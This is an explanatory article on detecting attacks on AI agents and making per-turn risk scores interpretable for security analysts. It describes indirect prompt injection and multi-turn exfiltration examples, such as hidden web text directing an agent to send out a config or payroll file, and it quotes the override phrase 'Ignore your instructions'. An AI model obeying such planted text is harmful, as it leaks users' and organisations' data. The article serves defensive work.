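# Making per-turn risk scores for AI agents interpretable enough for security operators to act on

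## What a per-turn risk score is and who acts on it

A per-turn risk score is a number that a detector computes at each step of an AI agent's work to estimate whether someone is attacking the agent or using it to do harm. Software can respond to the score automatically, for instance by blocking an action. It can also send an alarm to a security team, where a person has to decide what to do, usually with other alarms waiting. How well that person decides depends on the score's accuracy and on whether they can tell why the detector gave that score.

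### Agents and the attacks on them

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to act outside the conversation. It takes instructions from a user, reads outside content such as web pages and emails, and keeps a history that it uses in later steps. In *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, Yu, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) list reading files, sending messages and running shell commands among the actions an agent can take. An attacker who misleads an agent can get it to email a private file to a stranger, whereas a chatbot without tools can only produce bad text.

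Much of the security work on agents concerns prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a catalogue of software risks, defines it as a vulnerability in which prompts change a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The text need not be visible to a human reader, so long as the model parses it. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the manipulative instruction into the prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or a document, so the user may have done nothing wrong. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) explains that the output of every tool call goes back to the model as context, so an instruction hidden in that output can turn the agent towards the attacker's goal.

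Attackers can also spread their work over several turns. In the simplest case that Yu and colleagues simulate, the agent reads a sensitive file in one turn and emails it to an outside recipient in the next. In a longer version, the agent makes harmless web fetches before the theft. Reading files and sending emails are routine requests, so a check that looks at one prompt at a time can pass every step. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues more generally that harmful intent may show only when someone considers the earlier requests and tool calls together. An attacker can also combine these methods, for example by planting a document whose instructions unfold over four turns.

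### From a session to a number

The notation of Yu and colleagues is convenient for stating what the score is. A turn is a pair: x_t, what the agent receives at step t (a user's message, or content that a tool has added to its context), and a_t, the action it then proposes. A session is all the turns of one interaction. S_1:t stands for the part of the session up to turn t, and the order of inputs and actions in that part is the trajectory. The risk score at turn t is

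r_t = f(g(S_1:t))

The inner function, g, turns the session so far into features, which are numbers or yes/no flags. In the two-turn theft, the features at the second turn might record that the proposed tool sends email, that the recipient is new, and that the agent read a sensitive file one turn ago. The outer function, f, turns the features into one number. This function could be a short sum that a person can do on paper or, as in Yu and colleagues' detector, a model made of 180 decision trees.

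*THRD* (2026), a defence against multi-turn attacks on language models, rates each request from 1 to 5 and combines the ratings over time in a later step. Its rating describes the risk of the current turn, whereas r_t covers the whole session so far.

Yu and colleagues train their detector on partial sessions and label a partial session adversarial if the full session eventually leads to an unsafe event, such as a sensitive file leaving the organisation. A high score r_t at the first turn is therefore a forecast that the session will lead to an unsafe event. An operator who looks for something wrong in that turn may find nothing and be tempted to close the alarm.

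The detector sits between the agent's proposal and its execution. The agent proposes an action, the detector updates the features and computes r_t, and only then does the action run or not run. In sensitive settings, Yu and colleagues add, the detector may also run as soon as new content enters the agent's context, before the agent has proposed anything. Two thresholds, a lower τ₁ and an upper τ₂, divide the scores into three responses:

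- Allow, if r_t is below τ₁. The action runs.
- Restrict, if r_t is at least τ₁ but below τ₂. The system may disable privileged tools, ask for explicit confirmation, or send the interaction through a stricter audit.
- Block, if r_t is at least τ₂. The system refuses the action and logs it for inspection.

With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, say, a score of 0.62 on the outgoing email would hold the message until someone confirmed it.

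This placement distinguishes the per-turn score from an audit. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues study score each session once, after it has ended, so an alert can start an investigation but cannot stop the email. A per-turn score can stop it, but the software must respond within milliseconds, on partial evidence and too quickly for a person to take part. People get involved afterwards, or while the system holds a restricted action. Yu and colleagues do not describe the staff who would inspect a blocked action. An organisation large enough to have a security operations centre would naturally send the alarm there.

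### The operations centre and the life of an alarm

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its procedures and software, that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes it as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. A SOC's main software usually collects and correlates logs and alerts from many sources. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides the analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 does the initial sorting of alerts, called triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers and does forensic work. Tier 1 analysts are often junior, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), so the first person to see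 an agent's risk score may well be one of the SOC's least experienced analysts.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, covers security incidents of every kind, but it describes fairly well what happens next. In the blocked email example, the alert goes to the centre's staff and tools, perhaps with an automatically created ticket. An analyst looks at the surrounding activity and compares it with the organisation's criteria for an incident, allowing for known false positives. If the case meets the criteria, the team declares an incident, verifies it, and estimates its severity and urgency. NIST advises against handling incidents in order of arrival, since no centre has the staff for that. The team then contains the incident, which means keeping it from spreading. Software can do part of this automatically,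 but NIST recommends that human handlers also be able to choose containment actions. Throughout, the staff record what they did and preserve the integrity and origin of the records.

For an alarm about an agent, the operator's options come down to five:

- Close the alarm. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a mistake here lets the attack go on unseen.
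- Investigate further, by reading earlier turns, looking up the recipient or asking the user. This takes time, and the agent's task may be on hold meanwhile.
- Restrict the agent, for instance by taking away its email tool while the session continues. If the session was legitimate, the user gets a worse agent for a while.
- Stop the session. This is the surest way to contain an attack and the most expensive error if there was none. It may also exceed the operator's authority: NIST notes that leadership may reserve decisions such as shutting down a critical service.
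- Escalate to a more senior analyst. (NIST uses the word more broadly, for adding resources or time, and speaks of "elevation" when higher management gets involved.)

An operator can combine some of these, and it will often be sensible to restrict first and investigate second. But needless caution can do harm too. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) starts from the observation that analysts have limited capacity, so every unnecessary escalation can delay a more serious investigation. Tsegai and colleagues put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, and Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, only two of 20,000 alerts would be linked to one. These figures come from conventional security alerts, and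 those for alarms about agents may turn out less extreme, but an agent's alarm would join the same queue.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers describe detectors with a handful of measures, and it is easiest to see them on counts. Abbasi and colleagues tested a fairly simple detector, a logistic regression on which tools an agent called and how it behaved, using a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. Applying the rates they report to 10,000 sessions, of which attackers have hijacked 2%, gives roughly these counts:

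| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 154 | 46 | 200 |
| Benign | 1,882 | 7,918 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,036 | 7,964 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 154 of 200, or 0.77. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 1,882 of 9,800, or 0.19. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, here 154 of 2,036, or 0.076. Operators notice precision most directly because it describes the alerts in their queue, and about twelve in thirteen of these alerts are wrong. Some detectors also produce benign triggers, where legitimate activity really does meet the alarm's condition.

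F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. In the table it is 0.14. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It can't be computed from the table because it depends on the whole ranking, not on one threshold. This detector's AUC was 0.879, which sounds good even though its precision was only 0.076.

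The two figures are compatible because precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are, while AUC, recall and the false-positive rate do not. If half of the 10,000 sessions were attacks, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.79. So a precision figure means little without the base rate, the share of cases that are attacks.

The table doesn't show how false alarms add up when a detector scores every turn. Abbasi and colleagues count sessions, each scored once, but a per-turn detector can raise a false alarm at every turn. If it wrongly flagged 1% of benign turns, independently of one another, nearly 10% of benign ten-turn sessions would contain at least one false alarm. Errors within a session probably cluster, so the real figure would be lower. Readers therefore need to know whether a paper reports its false-positive rate per turn or per session.

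### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

None of these measures captures whether an operator can understand a score. Two broad approaches can help. One is to use an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow. For example, the detector might add 3 points for a recent read of a sensitive file, 2 for a new recipient and 1 for a tool that does not fit the user's request. The operator can then see that the email scored 5 because the first two conditions held, and can check both against the log. The other approach is to keep a more complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. Such an explanation might attribute most of a score of 0.91 to the sensitive read. It can be useful, but the operator then relies on both the model and the explanation method, and the explanation can mislead even when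 the score is right.

A model can be hard to follow even when its features are readable. Anyone can understand "turns since the first sensitive read", but that feature can still be an input to a model of 180 trees that nobody could work through during a shift. Yu and colleagues write that their features are "interpretable enough to support monitoring and debugging", which may well be true for the engineers who maintain the detector. They report no test with operators, who have a different job and less time.

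Such a test would measure whether the score and the information shown with it help the operator choose the right action more often or sooner, and whether a second person can check the choice later. The experimenters need alarms whose true cause they know, so that they can judge which action was right. They also need a comparison group that sees only the score, since otherwise any improvement might come from the score alone. Faster decisions are an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall, because an explanation that led operators to dismiss real attacks faster would do harm. The second person should check the choice using only the stored record of the turns, the feature values, the score, the thresholds in force at the time and the operator's reason.

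## What an operator needs from an alarm

In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target. The company's detection tool caught it, and a security team in Bangalore alerted colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) cite the case in *99% False Positives* as an example of detection working while the response fails. They also asked people who handle alarms what is wrong with the alarms. The answers concern ordinary security tools, such as intrusion detection systems, which watch networks and computers for signs of attack. Applying the answers to alarms about AI agents takes some inference, though many of the same people will probably handle both.

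### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners online and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of which were in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently report a security event when there was none, and 15 said they often have to judge whether an alert is accurate. But only six agreed that current intrusion detection systems are inadequate at detecting attacks, and seven disagreed. An earlier interview study that they cite found that analysts do not consider false positives a significant problem.

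The figure in the paper's title comes from an interview with a lead analyst, who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives and that staff had to look at them anyway. An incident responder at another centre said that some alarms are false, with no security event behind them, but that in their experience many more are benign triggers, where the activity matches the alarm's condition but someone had a legitimate reason for it. One manager gave the example of a rule that flags outdated versions of Java. The rule is always right, but many companies run outdated Java for business reasons, so operators get many alarms that nobody will act on.

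Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. That is plausible, but nobody counted the triggers. One analyst supplied the percentage, and their conclusion relies largely on the experience of someone who worked elsewhere.

The distinction still matters because the two problems need different fixes. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an agent reads a sensitive file and then emails a new recipient. If the detector misclassified a public document as sensitive, that is a false alarm, and its developers should fix the feature. If a payroll agent did send a salary file to the company's new auditor, that is a benign trigger, and the fix is to add context, such as a list of approved recipients. An operator who sees only a score of 0.91 can't tell which has happened, because the score doesn't show what condition the agent's behaviour met.

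Operators often can't switch off a noisy rule. The same manager had a customer who sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name. Those words are also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The centre had to keep the rule because it might catch a real attack.

### Alarms that give no reason

Three interviewees complained that commercial tools are black boxes. Often the vendor keeps the logic secret and gives the operator only a one-sentence description. The incident responder had little respect for alarms explained so poorly. Another lead analyst said that operators are "pretty blind" unless they can see the content that the rule matched and a little of what came after it. Without that, they can't confirm that anything bad has happened, and they may do nothing. Interviewees had more respect for alarms from rules their own centre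 had written, which combined several sources and whose logic they knew. But the analyst who wanted to see the matched content also complained about tools that show too much data.

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) report a similar complaint about machine learning from interviews with 18 practitioners in 2021 and 2022. Seven of the practitioners were managers, and only two were security analysts by job title. One manager compared machine learning to a car's check engine light, which shows that something is wrong but leaves somebody to spend time working out what. Complicated rules can have the same problem. When one fires, the same manager said, staff look for the person who wrote it and ask what it means.

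Mink and colleagues also asked about four kinds of explanation. For a file flagged as malicious, these would be the features that counted most (say, that it contacted an attacker's server), the detector's confidence, similar files from the past, and the file's own history. Each kind appealed to between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants. Because nobody had to use the explanations on a real alarm, the participants' reasons are more informative than these counts.

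The practitioners wanted explanations so that they could check whether the model was right and understand the attack. Several thought a confidence figure would help them check the model or decide which alarms to examine by hand, but none mentioned it as a way to understand the attack. One researcher said that a figure such as 72% makes security people nervous, because they want to be either right or wrong. A per-turn risk score is much the same kind of number. Operators can use it to order the queue, but not to find out what the agent did.

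They also worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive, and that a long one could overwhelm the analyst with detail. Only experiments with operators can settle whether explanations do more good than harm.

### Five properties of a useful alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues turn their interviewees' complaints into five properties, whose initials spell REACT. They frame them as advice for tools that use machine learning:

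- Reliable: the detector looks for a specific malicious activity, using features that are neither very broad nor likely to change from week to week. Its developers count false alarms and benign triggers separately and use operators' feedback on both.
- Explainable: the operator gets a reason that someone without AI expertise can understand, and can judge from it when to trust the detector and when to rely on their own judgement.
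- Analytical: the tool helps operators pursue the questions they ask during an investigation, such as whether the activity is still going on. It supports their reasoning and does not try to automate all of it.
- Contextual: the alarm takes account of the network, the customer's business and outside knowledge about threats. One analyst learned to check where a customer was based after a lack of traffic on a Friday turned out to reflect local working hours.
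- Transferable: the organisation can adapt the detector to its own systems, since the same behaviour may be normal in one place and alarming in another.

The paper does not test whether alarms that follow these recommendations lead to better decisions. The researchers found their interviewees through institutional contacts, mostly in the security industry, so other centres may have different priorities. Of the five, reliability and transferability depend on how someone builds and tunes the detector, and wording in the alarm cannot make up for their absence. The other three more directly affect what the operator sees.

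### Correct decisions and defensible reasons

Interviews record what operators believe they need, which may differ from what they do when triaging an alarm. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this in one SOC in the German-Austrian-Swiss area. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts received six cases that the centre's own systems had raised weeks earlier. They had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but could not consult colleagues or use AI. They had to classify each alarm as a true or false positive and write down why.

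Three reviewers graded the explanations. They generally accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if another analyst could have used it, but they never accepted one that came with a wrong decision.

| Case | Cause | Type | Correct decisions (of 12) | Accepted explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduled vulnerability scan | False positive | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | False positive | 11 | 1 |
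| 3 | Blocked connection to an attacker's server | True positive | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | Windows checking its internet connection | False positive | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Unstable WiFi connection | False positive | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | Malicious script, quarantined | True positive | 10 | 4 |

The analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 answers (83%). Three of those 60 answers had no explanation, and only 22 of the other 57 (39%) identified the actual cause. (The last column adds up to 23, but the paper gives the total as 22.) The analysts therefore made the right decision and identified the cause in only 31% of all answers.

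In case 2, eleven analysts correctly called the alarm a false positive, and one of them explained it as an Ubuntu download. But this centre considers such downloads worth investigating because they can conceal malicious activity. The alarm was harmless because a rule explicitly permitted what the developers were doing. An analyst who applied the download explanation to the next alarm might close one that should stay open. In case 6, some analysts wrote that the security software had recognised the tool as malicious, which was true but would be true of any alarm from that software.

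A correct decision does not prove that an analyst understood the alert. Four of the six cases were false positives, so an analyst who called every case a false positive would have scored 67%. These analysts clearly did better than that, since they recognised the real threats in 19 of 24 answers. The problem is much worse in a live queue. If attacks were as rare as at the centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 99.99% of the time.

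To be interpretable enough, an alarm must therefore help the operator make the correct decision and give a reason for it that holds up when they hand the case to a colleague, answer a customer, or face a later review of the records. An accurate score with no explanation might lead operators to the right action but leave them unable to justify it, and a fluent explanation might help them justify the wrong action.

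The study suggests putting the decisive evidence in the alarm itself, although Moosmann and colleagues did not try this. Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was already in the logs or in the centre's database of its own equipment. They explained case 1 best, where knowing the scanner's identity was enough to resolve the case. They did badly when the evidence was spread across several fields (case 5) or among more than 31,000 events (case 4). Neither experience nor confidence was a good predictor of how well an analyst would explain a case.

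The study covered twelve analysts at one centre and six hand-picked cases, so it can't establish how often operators in general fail to explain themselves, and the paper doesn't claim that it can. The conditions were also hard. The analysts had about five minutes per case and couldn't ask colleagues, although 92% of them normally consult someone when unsure. Some may have known the cause but worded it badly. Marking free text also takes judgement, and one of the three reviewers initially rejected "developer test", the only accepted explanation of case 2.

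The paper's main description treats case 4 as a false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, correct decisions fall to 54 of 72, or 75%, which still leaves a wide gap between deciding and explaining.

### What current products put in an alarm

Two vendors' documentation gives an idea of what an alarm about an agent contains today. Microsoft describes a preview feature of Defender for Endpoint that protects agents running on a user's computer, currently the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool response. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a documentation page with hidden text telling it to read a local configuration file and post the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the injection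 in the tool response and blocks the action. In audit mode, it would only raise the alert and let the action continue.

The SOC receives an alert titled "Suspicious AI prompt injection", with details of the detection and a process tree showing which program started which. In a separate announcement, Microsoft promises the analyst "agent and session context". The inspection points correspond well to turns, since each is a definite moment in the agent's work. But the feature's documentation mentions no numeric risk score or comparison with what the agent normally does.

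Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* covers agents that run on Google's own hosting service. Its detectors, also in preview, monitor the programs and scripts that run in the agent's environment, along with various logs. Each alarm, which Google calls a finding, has a descriptive name, such as "Exfiltration: AI Agent Initiated CloudSQL Exfiltration to External Bucket". An operator who knows the terms can tell from this name that an agent exported a database to storage outside the organisation. Google rates this finding as high severity by default.

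Some findings include context. If someone uses an agent's account to look up that account's own permissions, the severity is low when the request was authorised and high when it was not. Another detector reports when a program that does not normally start a command shell starts one. The finding for malicious Python code is less helpful. According to its description, a machine-learning model judged the code from its content, and from that alone an operator learns little more than that something may be wrong.

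Google Cloud describes its findings in terms of programs and system calls, not turns. An operator who wants to know which web page or user request led to the export would have to trace it back through the session. The runtime service discards events it classifies as harmless, so the operator has to get that history from other logs.

### A checklist for alarms about agents

An operator should be able to answer the five questions below from the alarm itself. The example is an agent that has read a payroll file and is about to email it to an outside address. The studies support some of the questions better than others, and no study tested the whole list.

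1. What happened? The alarm should name the action and its current state: "The agent tried to email the payroll file to an outside address, and the system is holding the message." The check engine light complaint is the main evidence here. The current state needs care, because one of the weakest performers in the study by Moosmann and colleagues wrote that the action "was prevented, it is OK". Blocking one email does not remove the planted instruction that may have caused it.

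2. At which turn? The operator needs the turn that raised the alarm and any earlier turn that contributed, here the one in which the agent read the file. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of the three studies of practitioners dealt with agents. But the analysts struggled when they had to assemble clues from several places. If the score is a forecast from an early turn, the alarm should say so.

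3. Which evidence? The alarm should show the relevant log entries: the file's name and sensitivity label, the recipient's address, and the text that seems to have prompted the email. This has the best support. Operators asked Alahmadi and colleagues for the matched content, and case 6 shows how little an analyst can say when their only reason is that the tool flagged something.

4. Compared with what normal behaviour? Perhaps the agent has never written to this address before, or perhaps it sends the same file to the same auditor every month. Operators need this to recognise benign triggers, as the examples of outdated Java and the quiet Friday show. The alarm should also state whether the user asked for the email and whether a rule permits it, since a permission was what settled case 2.

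5. What should the operator do next? Opinions differ most on this one. A manager in the study by Mink and colleagues wanted to know exactly which addresses and ports to block, but also warned that specific advice is riskier than a general explanation when the detector is wrong. Another manager thought such advice might duplicate or contradict the centre's playbooks, its approved procedures for each type of incident. A cautious design would link to the relevant playbook and suggest a check that could change the decision, such as asking the user whether they know the recipient.

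## Choosing signals that can be checked against the log

An alarm can show its evidence only if the detector's features correspond to something in the log. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on projects in five fields to argue that models are only as interpretable as their features. In security, analysts dealt with infected machines that look up computer-generated web addresses to find their controller. The detector's features included the number of failed look-ups and the randomness of the addresses, but the analysts found the raw log entries more useful because they had to investigate the specific addresses a machine had tried. The developers then had to trace each feature value back to the entries behind it.

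The features that researchers propose for agents vary a lot in how easily anyone could check them against the log. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, the current version of their framework paper, sort 42 features into five groups. They describe typical features in each group but do not list all 42.

### The five groups

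The 11 prompt features describe the text of the current turn. They include its length, its token count (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads), and flags for suspicious keywords, conflicting instructions, attempts to override earlier instructions, and signs that someone wants extra privileges. They mainly target direct injection and resemble older detectors that look at one prompt at a time.

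The 8 session features summarise what has happened so far: retries and repetition, denied or failed actions, recent contact with untrusted content, the variety of tools used, and semantic drift (how far the session's subject has moved). They can catch persistence, such as an attacker who rewords a refused request until it works. Payment-fraud systems compute similar signals over minutes or hours, but Yu and colleagues count turns because their setting has no clock times.

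Five of the six tool features record whether the agent proposes to fetch a web page, summarise, read a local file, send an email or run a shell command. The feature for the proposed tool is 1 and the other four are 0. The sixth feature, task-tool mismatch, is 1 when the tool does not fit the user's request.

The six context features describe the agent's surroundings and are aimed at indirect injection. They include whether outside content is present, whether it contains suspicious patterns, whether a sensitive resource is involved, and whether a risky action follows the outside content.

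Yu and colleagues call the remaining 11 features "fraud-inspired". "Trajectory features" is a plainer name, since they describe the order of events across turns, and in the authors' own tests they contributed most to detection. The main ones work as follows:

- Cumulative tool risk. Each tool has a risk value ρ, and the feature is the running total, C_t = ρ_1 + … + ρ_t. A second feature is the change since the previous turn, C_t − C_(t−1). A third flags risk that rises steadily, as when an agent moves step by step from low-risk to high-risk tools. This flag presumably tests the individual risk values, because a running total of non-negative numbers never falls.
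- Action burst. This is the number of high-risk tool calls in the last three turns, divided by three. It targets attacks in which the agent reads several sensitive files back to back and then sends everything at once.
- Novelty. One flag covers the email recipient and another the file path. Each is 1 if the value is absent from a reference profile, which the developers build from benign training sessions only. Yu and colleagues compare these flags to the "new device" warnings in account-fraud systems.
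- Read-to-send distance. This is the number of turns between the first sensitive read in a session and a later send to an outside recipient. It targets thefts that an attacker splits across turns.

Two of these definitions can mislead. Cumulative risk grows with the length of the session, so seven harmless web fetches with a risk of 1 each total 7, as much as a short theft might. Distance is counted from the *first* sensitive read, so if an agent reads one sensitive file at turn 2 and another at turn 9, then sends an email at turn 10, the distance is 8, even though the agent may be sending the file it read at turn 9.

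### A four-turn session

The following example session and its risk values are invented. A finance employee asks an agent to check a supplier's new prices and summarise the month's payroll costs.

| Turn | Action | Tool risk | Cumulative risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the supplier's web page | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Reads the payroll file | 3 | 4 | +3 |
| 3 | Summarises | 0 | 4 | 0 |
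| 4 | Proposes an email to an outside address it has never used | 3 | 7 | +3 |

At turn 4, the burst score covers turns 2, 3 and 4. The file read and the email are high-risk but the summary is not, so the score is 2/3. The first sensitive read was at turn 2, so the read-to-send distance is 4 − 2 = 2. The recipient flag is 1, and the path flag is 0 because the agent opens the same payroll file every month.

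A benign trigger, such as the agent sending a summary to a new auditor under a standing instruction, would produce all the same trajectory values, so an operator has to look at the events behind them.

### What an operator can verify

A reasonable test of a feature is whether an operator can reproduce its value from the log and any written list it depends on. Features fall into three classes by how well they pass this test.

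- Logged facts. The agent read a file, it proposed the email tool, the system denied an action, or an address is missing from the profile. The operator checks one entry, or looks up one value in a list.
- Counts over a window. These include retries, the variety of tools, cumulative risk, the burst score and the read-to-send distance. The operator recounts, which is quick if the alarm names the turns and slow otherwise.
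- Judgements by another component. These include task-tool mismatch, semantic drift, "suspicious" content and a "sensitive" file. The log may contain the verdict, but an operator can't recompute it.

Ordered sequences of actions can also be checked against the log. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that inspects each action before it runs and looks for known chains, such as reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it outside. The system goes through the session in order and never counts one action as two steps in a chain. The matching is deterministic, so anyone who runs it on the same history gets the same result.

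Many features combine inputs from different classes, and these features are only as checkable as their least checkable input. The read-to-send distance, for example, is a subtraction, but it starts from a "sensitive" read. If "sensitive" means that the file's owner labeled it, the operator can look at the label. If a classifier decided from the file's contents, the operator can trust the distance only as far as the classifier.

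A judgement feature therefore moves the unexplained step from the score to the feature. Suppose most of an alarm's score comes from task-tool mismatch. The operator knows which feature mattered, but still has to find out why an email was flagged as not fitting the request. Yu and colleagues define the flag without explaining how a live system would decide this. If a language model decides, the flag is also a black box, even though it has a readable name.

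The upstream component can also make mistakes that an operator wouldn't guess from its name. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, a 2026 paper, reports that models trained to resist injection increasingly suppressed the later questions in a five-question prompt, even when all five were harmless. If a component with a similar shortcut supplied the "suspicious content" flag, the flag might depend on where a sentence appeared on the page.

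Developers can often make a judgement checkable. They can replace it with a written list of sensitive folders or high-risk tools, or keep the component that makes the judgement and store its name and version with the passage it judged. Yang's system stores a short piece of evidence with each risk factor it detects, which an operator can read in seconds. For task-tool mismatch, the alarm can show the user's request beside the proposed action.

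Using only features that operators can check against the log can reduce detection, depending on which features remain. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, classified completed agent sessions as benign or attacked. With metadata alone (the tool's name, a code computed from its parameters, and the length of its response), detectors reached an AUC of about 0.64 on tasks that were not in the training data. With embeddings, which turn the text of each call's arguments and response into 768 numbers that no operator can check against a log, the AUC exceeded 0.89. Metadata was less useful because the attacks mostly changed the content of calls and left their structure alone.

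Text matching is a promising compromise. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) presents a defence that traces where each argument of a tool call came from. One of its 17 features counts the arguments whose value appears word for word in untrusted content that the agent read earlier. Another gives the share of arguments whose value appears in the user's request. An operator can repeat both checks with a text search. In the payroll session, the search might find the outside address on the supplier's page but not in the employee's request, which would be much stronger evidence than the address being new.

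On their own benchmark, the full system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of benign runs. A tree model using the 17 features made 96.1% of the decisions, and the rest went to a list of known values or to a language model acting as judge. These results suggest that a detector can use content and still give the operator something to check. They don't show that text matching beats embeddings, because Zavrak's figures come from different attacks.

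The text search also protects against a misleading account from the agent. Sequeira and Iqbal have the agent report the source of every argument, but they do not fully trust its answers. If the agent names the user's request as the source of an address that came from an email, the search exposes the error.

Text matching works less well once the agent has rewritten something. Zavrak links two calls if the opening 50 characters of one response, or any of its first five words with more than four characters, reappear in a later call's arguments. To avoid accidental matches, it skips responses longer than 1,000 characters. A payroll file could easily exceed that limit, and the summary at turn 3 may not repeat the file's opening words.

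### A sentence for each feature

A feature can be written in ordinary English and still confuse the person reading it. Zytek and colleagues found that social workers who screened reports of child abuse were confused by features such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". An operator who sees "recipient_novelty = 1" would have a similar problem. The table gives a sentence for each main feature of the payroll session at turn 4. The details about labels, dates and earlier use are also invented.

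| Feature | Value | What the operator should see | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override keywords | 0 | "The employee's request contains none of the listed override phrases." | Fact, given the list |
| Denied actions | 0 | "The system has not refused any action in this session." | Count |
| Semantic drift | Depends on the component | "The session began with supplier prices and payroll costs. The agent now proposes an email." | Judgement |
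| Proposed tool | Email | "The agent wants to send an email, and the system is holding it." | Fact |
| Task-tool mismatch | 1 | "The employee asked for a price check and a summary. The request does not mention an email." | Judgement, with the text to check it |
| Outside content | 1 | "At turn 1, the agent read a web page from outside the organisation." | Fact |
| Suspicious content | 0 | "The content scanner flagged nothing on that page. Open the stored copy to check." | Judgement |
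| Sensitive file | 1 | "At turn 2, the agent read the payroll file, which the finance team labels confidential." | Fact, given the label |
| Cumulative risk | 7 | "The four actions total 7 risk points: web page 1, file 3, summary 0, email 3." | Count |
| Change in risk | +3 | "The proposed email adds 3 of those points." | Count |
| Rising risk | 0 | "Risk did not rise at every turn. It fell at turn 3." | Count |
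| Action burst | 2/3 | "Two of the last three actions were high-risk: the file read at turn 2 and the email at turn 4." | Count |
| New recipient | 1 | "The agent did not write to this address in any profiled session from July to September." | Fact, given the profile |
| New file path | 0 | "The agent opened this file in earlier profiled sessions." | Fact, given the profile |
| Read-to-send distance | 2 | "The agent proposes an outside email two turns after it first read a confidential file." | Count |

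Each sentence is limited to what its feature can establish. Read-to-send distance can't show that the email contains payroll data, so its sentence doesn't include that, and the operator has to open the draft to check. The scanner's zero doesn't rule out an attack, because a component that looks for suspicious text can miss one. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their language-model judge will not reliably catch a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number on it.

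All fifteen sentences would be too many for one alarm. For this session, it would probably be enough to show the held email, the new address, the confidential file and the employee's request, with the rest one click away.

### Failures and remedies

Harmless text can trigger keyword flags. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes tests of defended models on 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". One defence, StruQ, refused about 70% of them, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing versions of code. False positives can also increase with the number of such words. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while another model, LLaDA-Guard, had no false positives in the same tests.

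A readable model can still flag harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) included a logistic regression that adds up a weight for each word. Even at its most favourable threshold, it flagged 24% of harmless prompts about security-related subjects, taken from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts as a stress test, so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower, but agents that work for developers or security staff will see a lot of similar text. The synthetic sessions of Yu and colleagues could hardly have revealed this problem, since even a filter that required three keyword matches had a precision of 1.00 on them.

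The remedy is to record who wrote the words and what the agent did next. An alarm is warranted when "Ignore your instructions" appears on a web page and the agent then sends an email that nobody requested, but usually not when the phrase appears in a developer's question about prompt injection. The alarm should also quote the matched passage, so that an operator can recognise a manual page at once. Retraining on harmless examples may help less than developers expect. Shire and Kim found that it nearly eliminated false positives on their curated test prompts but left most of them on prompts from public collections. A team should therefore test its keyword flags on its own traffic.

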